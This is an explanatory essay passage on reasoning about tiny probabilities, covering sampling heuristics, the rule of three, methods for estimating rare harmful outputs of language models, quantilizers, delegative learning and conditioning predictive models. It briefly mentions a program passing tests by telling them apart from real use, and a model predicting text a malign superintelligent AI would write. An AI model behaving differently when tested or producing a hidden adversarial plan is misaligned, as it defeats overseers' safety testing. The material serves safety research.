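Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* also defends leaving out small probabilities, but relies less on a theory of rational choice. It argues that evidence seldom determines a very small probability precisely, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round it to zero. The argument is more plausible for the stranger's threat than for a lottery, where the odds are known. Even for the threat, not knowing whether the chance is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁵ isn't a reason to think it is zero. If the agent can be confident that the chance is below 10⁻⁹, the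 earlier bound still applies, and rounding is safe when 2dR is small enough.

### Imagining a few cases

People rarely apply a threshold. They often imagine a few ways things could go and choose the action that works best in those cases. If a person imagines k cases, drawn independently with their true probabilities, an event with probability p has a (1 − p)ᵏ chance of appearing in none of them.

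| Probability of the event | Missed in 1 case | Missed in 10 cases | Missed in 100 cases | Missed in 2,500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.75% |

Unlike a threshold, this method doesn't depend on how anyone describes the risks. A thousand bends that each carry a one-in-a-million risk of disaster produce disasters in the imagined cases about as often as a single one-in-a-thousand risk. But luck determines which risks the person overlooks. If a rare disaster turns up in one of 100 imagined cases, she will treat it as though its probability were 1%.

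Some evidence suggests that people decide this way. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) discusses an analysis of more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories. An ideal reasoner would average over all the sorting rules that might be correct. Each person's answers fitted one or a few rules better than they fitted this average, although the group's combined answers came close to it. In another study, participants estimated quantities such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. Different people's guesses were spread out much like the real baking times.

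Vul and colleagues then calculated how much accuracy such a person loses. In their model, she chooses between two actions, one of which is correct. She imagines k possible states of the world and picks the action that is correct in most of them. Suppose one action has a 70% chance of being correct. Someone who knew this would always pick it and be right 70% of the time. Someone who imagines only one state picks it 70% of the time, and is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

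If every probability from 50% to 100% is equally likely, guessing is right 50% of the time, and choosing with perfect knowledge of the probabilities is right 75% of the time. Choosing based on one imagined case is right 67% of the time, and using three raises this to 70%, so most of the benefit comes from the first case.

More thinking also leaves less time for other decisions. Vul and colleagues assume that a person gains 1 from a correct choice and loses 1 from a wrong one. If acting takes less than about ten times as long as imagining a case, she gains the most per hour by imagining only one. If she loses nothing from wrong choices, she shouldn't imagine any cases unless acting takes at least twice as long as imagining one. Rules that let her stop early when the first few cases agree led to similarly small numbers of imagined cases.

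This result does not justify ignoring rare disasters, because in the model every mistake is equally bad. One imagined case is enough for choosing between a bridge and a tunnel when the only risk is a traffic jam, but not when the tunnel might collapse. Vul and colleagues cite a statistics textbook's advice that 100 samples are often enough, but that 2,500 or more may be needed to avoid discounting rare events.

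### Giving extreme outcomes more attention

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, consider decisions in which some mistakes are worse than others. Their first example is Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, where surviving has a utility of 1 and dying has a utility of −10⁹. Someone who imagines outcomes at their true frequencies must imagine 51 of them to decline the game at least 99.99% of the time. If death instead has a probability of one in a million, as when riding a motorcycle without a helmet, the risk still lowers her expected utility by about 1,000, but she must imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have a 50% chance of imagining death even once.

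Their alternative, utility-weighted sampling, is a form of importance sampling. The person imagines an outcome o with a probability proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − E[u]|

where p(o) is its true probability, u(o) is the utility gained or lost by taking the action, and E[u] is the average gain. She then reduces the weight of the extreme outcomes to correct for having imagined them too often. Lieder and colleagues derive this formula as the one that makes the estimate vary least from one set of imagined cases to another.

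If each of the motorcyclist's rides without a disaster has a utility of 1, the average is about −999. The formula gives 10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 1,000 for the disaster and about 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 for an ordinary ride, so she imagines the disaster half the time. Her chance of missing it in ten cases falls from 99.999% to about 0.1%. If she imagines one disaster and one ordinary ride, their corrected weights are 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³, which give the correct average of −999.

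The formula includes the average that the person is trying to find. Lieder and colleagues suggest that memory provides a substitute. In their model, an experience leaves a stronger trace the further its utility was from a reference point set by earlier experience, and stronger traces come to mind more often. They imagine a gambler who has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once. If his reference point is his average result, a loss of about 26 cents, he is as likely to recall the win as all the losses combined.

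The correction is only partial when the person imagines few cases, so the model predicts that people will exaggerate extreme events. Lieder and colleagues cite experiments in which participants remembered extreme outcomes more often than equally frequent moderate ones, overestimated their frequency and gave them too much weight in their choices. In their own data, the more extreme an event was, the more people overestimated its frequency. This supports the link between extremity and memory, but it doesn't show that the exaggeration makes any particular choice better. People's fear of terrorism, for example, may be an overreaction.

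Utility-weighted sampling does nearly the opposite of what Monton recommends. Someone who used it would keep thinking of the stranger's nuclear war, and whether she gave up her wallet would depend on how accurately she could judge a tiny probability. It works best for dangers that are rare but familiar, such as motorcycle accidents. In the memory version, she won't think of a kind of accident that she has never experienced or heard of, however bad it would be.

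## Can these shortcuts be trusted when a mistake would be catastrophic?

Engineers can look for failures that nobody has experienced yet by testing a system many times before people use it. Suppose a program fails disastrously once in ten million uses. The chance that a million tests all miss this failure is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 90%. If people then use the program a billion times, it will cause about 100 disasters on average.

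### What a clean record proves

If a failure has probability p, N independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the tests would be more than 95%. So after N tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N, which is called the rule of three.

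After a million tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure, or about 95 years of testing at one per second. The limit also restricts what an agent can safely leave out of an expected utility calculation. If a disaster would mean a loss of a billion, an agent that ignores it after a million clean tests could be overlooking an expected loss of 3,000 per use.

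The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Running the same 1,000 inputs 1,000 times each gives much weaker evidence than running a million different ones. A program that can distinguish tests from real use might pass every test and fail afterwards.

### Estimating what the tests miss

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) made an early attempt to do better, using three small language models. They fed the models different kinds of random strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimated how often a model would rank a given target token as the most likely next one. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion random strings of each kind, and kept targets with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling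 would usually find no string that made the model rank the target first.

Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for strings likely to produce the target token. Another method, which didn't need to find such strings, recorded the model's internal activity just before the output, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The result is reliable only if the two parts are independent. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the method of combining parts. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve did barely better than always guessing the same number.

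Importance sampling fails when the dangerous inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

Wu and Hilton's comparison also relied on information that a real tester wouldn't have. Their measure of error is undefined when an estimate is zero, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which is a dangerous mistake in a safety test because it treats a possible failure as impossible.

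Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages. It keeps the cases that come closest to producing it, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process with a stricter standard each time. If one case in ten passes at each of eight stages, the estimate is 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸. The method varies the model's internal activity rather than its input, so it depends on an assumption about how that activity is distributed.

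Which method is best depends on how bad an underestimate is. If the true rate is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton's measure is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. Recombination beat Parulekar and Liu's method on this measure because recombination tends to overestimate. When they penalised both kinds of error about equally, their method won on two of the three models and tied on the third. Someone guarding against a catastrophe may prefer recombination's overestimates, although they come from a flaw in that method and not from better knowledge of the danger.

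These experiments covered only single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied full replies to 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it chose the most likely token at each step. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

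Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid drawing so many replies. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then sampled from the altered model. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate a risk of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 replies from the unaltered model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to reach rare replies, but its experiments concern the readability of a story-writing model's text.

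A low estimate for one request may not hold for a slightly different one. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues put the chance of a harmful reply from another small model, Phi-4, at about one in a million. For one of 25 paraphrases, the estimate was 19%. The smallest estimates are also hard to verify. The check against ordinary sampling used 10,000 replies per request. If none of those replies is harmful, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below three in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's internals and relies on another language model to recognise harm, and that other model may miss it.

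### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

Importance sampling causes the failures it measures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. The alternative is to extrapolate from near-failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by estimating, for each test query, the probability p that the model responds with some harmful behaviour. This is informative even if the model never misbehaves during the test, because a query with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm is more worrying than one with a one-in-a-billion chance. They give each query the score

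ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. They then assume that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line, aψ + b. This is one of three patterns that the mathematics of extreme values allows under fairly general conditions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. On the line, the exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries that almost certainly produced no harm can predict a query that causes harm one time in ten.

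Jones and colleagues tested their method on queries about making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same computer-generated collection, and never forecast for more than about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A developer who tests a million queries before ten billion uses has to extrapolate ten times further, to users who may behave differently.

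Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method can fail badly on real prompts. They took user-written prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the later set of prompts was only about eight times as large as the test set.

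The straight line may bend beyond the test data, or the test may contain none of the queries that cause the worst failures. Suppose one query in 100,000 is dangerous. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including no dangerous ones, while a million queries in real use will include about ten. If the dangerous queries have little in common with the others, no method of extrapolating from the test can detect them.

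Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model to make its failures more predictable. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that represents real use. They measure the forecast's error and adjust the model to reduce it, but only through changes that should lower the model's risk scores. The squared error fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated grid with rare traps. On the toxic prompts, the median reduction for one small model was a factor of 3.3. The training inputs still have to include the dangerous kind, because otherwise failures on those inputs don't affect the error that training reduces.

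### Staying close to a trusted source

An agent can also limit the damage from actions whose dangers nobody has estimated. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers the values of actions simply because they are rare in its record. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design with a simple guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an expected utility maximiser whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

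A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades that careful human traders make. It ranks these actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to how often the traders would choose each one. With a q of 0.1, it picks from the best 10%. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

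Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by each action's cost and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's. This holds for any non-negative cost function, including ones the designer never thought of.

Suppose the traders' profits are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000 per trade, and one trade in a million causes a crash that costs other people $1 billion. The quantilizer ranks trades by profit alone.

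| Fraction q | Average profit | Highest possible expected cost of crashes | Profit minus that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the traders) | $50,000 | $1,000 | $49,000 |
| 0.1 | $95,000 | $10,000 | $85,000 |
| 0.01 | $99,500 | $100,000 | −$500 |
| 0.001 | $99,950 | $1,000,000 | −$900,050 |

With a q of 0.1, the quantilizer nearly doubles the profit at a modest risk, even if every trade that causes a crash is among the most profitable. At 0.01, the possible damage outweighs the profit. At one in a million, the bound is useless because it allows a crash every time.

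The bound also depends on how safe the trusted source is. A record of a million trades without a crash shows only that the crash rate is probably below three in a million, and a rate of three in a million would triple every cost in the table. The bound weakens further if the quantilizer makes a series of separate choices. Suppose a crash requires three reckless trades in a row, and the traders make each one independently one time in 100. Their chance of a crash is one in a million. A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 could make each reckless trade one time in ten, which raises the chance of a crash to one in 1,000. To keep the original bound, it would have to choose among plans for the whole series.

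A quantilizer doesn't need to evaluate actions outside the support of the trusted distribution, so it never has to divide by zero to do so. It can't discover a good action that the traders would never take, but it also can't cause a disaster by an indirect route that they would never use. If the traders would never write a program that maximises profit at any cost, the quantilizer won't write one either.

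Choosing from the distribution is easy. Drawing ten of the traders' actions and taking the best gives the same bound as a q of 0.1, because an action can be chosen only if it is among the ten draws. Obtaining the right distribution is harder. If a program that imitates the traders makes the disastrous trade once in 10,000 times instead of once in a million, the expected cost is 100 times higher before the quantilizer selects anything. In a discussion on the Forethought newsletter, someone replied that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

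### Asking for help near a possible trap

In delegative learning, the trusted source is an advisor who can take over at particular moments. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) first proves that a learner needs some help or prior knowledge. In one world, action a gives a reward of 1 each time, while taking b even once leads to a reward of 0 forever. In another world, the actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in has at least a 50% chance of ruining itself in one of them, however it chooses. Many learning methods with proven guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that no mistake is fatal, or by accepting many fatal mistakes during training.

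Kosoy's agent can act for itself or let the advisor choose. Each of its hypotheses describes both the world and the advisor's behaviour. The advisor must be "sane", which means that she never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and always has more than some minimum probability ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. An action that the advisor sometimes takes is therefore safe. The agent proceeds as follows:

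1. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it considers each one, and plans the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible.
3. If so, it takes the action. Otherwise it lets the advisor choose, and learns from her choice and from what follows.
4. It discards hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold, and from time to time picks a new one to follow.

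Suppose a driver isn't sure whether a track ends at a cliff, and a local guide is sitting beside her. Under one of her hypotheses, the track is deadly and the guide would never take it, so she lets him drive. If he takes the track, she can rule out that hypothesis and drive there herself from then on.

Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss compared with the best policy shrinks as it plans further ahead. If it plans over about H rounds, the bound on this loss is proportional to 1/H^¼, and the number of times it asks its advisor for help grows in proportion to H^¼. When H increases 10,000-fold, the bound falls to a tenth and the number of requests rises tenfold, so the agent needs the advisor in a smaller share of rounds.

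The bound is weak for realistic periods. With 100 hypotheses, 10 actions and ε = 0.1, the bound on the loss in any one possible world rules nothing out until H reaches about 9 × 10¹³, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1. The agent may learn much faster in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The guarantee does not exclude every disaster either. The agent may discard the true hypothesis because it looks too unlikely, and then treat a trap as safe. In the theorem, the threshold falls as H grows, which keeps this risk small. The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and that one of the hypotheses is true. The condition on the advisor is hard to meet, because even a careful surgeon or engineer sometimes makes a fatal mistake, and Kosoy mentions surgery and expensive spacecraft as uses where such mistakes are unacceptable.

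A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* who favours delegative learning doubts the post's expectation that an agent can recognise most traps from indirect evidence. If an agent takes many simple hypotheses seriously, some of them will predict well until a critical decision, then give a prediction designed to manipulate the agent's choice, and their past accuracy will give no warning of this. Delegative learning helps because the agent hands over that very decision.

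Whether a decision involves a trap can also depend on how the agent describes its uncertainty. In the commenter's example, action A leads to heaven with a probability of 70% and otherwise to hell, while B gives even odds. If these are the chances in a single world, A is the better bet. But if each possible world already determines where A and B lead, A is a trap in some worlds and B in others. An advisor who doesn't know which world she is in can't be sane in all of them, so asking her does not remove the risk. The commenter concludes that we can't realistically design an agent that will almost certainly deal with every trap, but that we can realistically aim for one that makes the best choice given what we ourselves believe.

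### What follows from a very unlikely premise

A predictive model, such as a language model trained only to continue text, estimates what would follow a given beginning. Someone could give it the title page of a paper that solves a hard scientific problem and have it predict the rest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that asking such a model for more advanced work means conditioning on something less likely, which adds to the risk. The most likely explanation for an extraordinary paper may be that a malign superintelligent AI wrote it, and the model would then predict what such an AI would write.

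Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns a 1% probability to a malign AI existing, and that such an AI would write the requested paper 10% of the time. If no such AI exists, people might write the paper.

| Request | Chance that people write it | Probability that a malign AI wrote it, given that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary good paper | 50% | 0.2% |
| An outstanding paper | 1% | 9% |
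| A historic breakthrough | 0.01% | 91% |

The AI contributes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the probability of the breakthrough and people contribute 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099, so the AI's share is 91%. That answer is correct, so a more accurate model would not change it. The problem has the same form as the cosmic-ray case, where the agent's turning right was mostly evidence of damage. Here, though, someone may carry out a plan that its author designed to look helpful.

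The quantilizer's inequality also applies to premises:

P(danger | premise) ≤ P(danger) / P(premise)

The ordinary paper has a probability of about 50%, so the chance that a malign AI is behind it is at most about 2%. The breakthrough has a probability of only about 0.1%, less than the danger's 1%, so the inequality sets no limit on that chance.

A researcher can reduce the risk by asking for less at a time. If they replaced the breakthrough with 20 ordinary papers, each with an independent 0.2% risk, the chance that at least one came from a malign AI would be about 4%. But 20 ordinary papers may not add up to a breakthrough, and each new request adds to the risk.

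She could also choose a premise that makes a malign author less likely, such as a note saying that people wrote the paper in a world without advanced AI. But the model conditions on the note's text, whether or not it is true. If papers by people always carried the note and a malign AI would forge it one time in 20, the probability that the breakthrough had a malign author would fall from 91% to 34%.

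*Conditioning Predictive Models* says most of its strategies are meant to reduce this kind of risk without increasing others, but users will probably have to trade one risk for another at some point. It also says that conditioning on a good outcome can work much better than hoping for one, mainly when the model assigns a probability well below 50% to a malign superintelligent AI already existing. If that probability were 90% in the example, even the ordinary paper would have a 64% chance of coming from a malign AI. A user who doesn't know the model's estimate can't tell how dangerous her request is.
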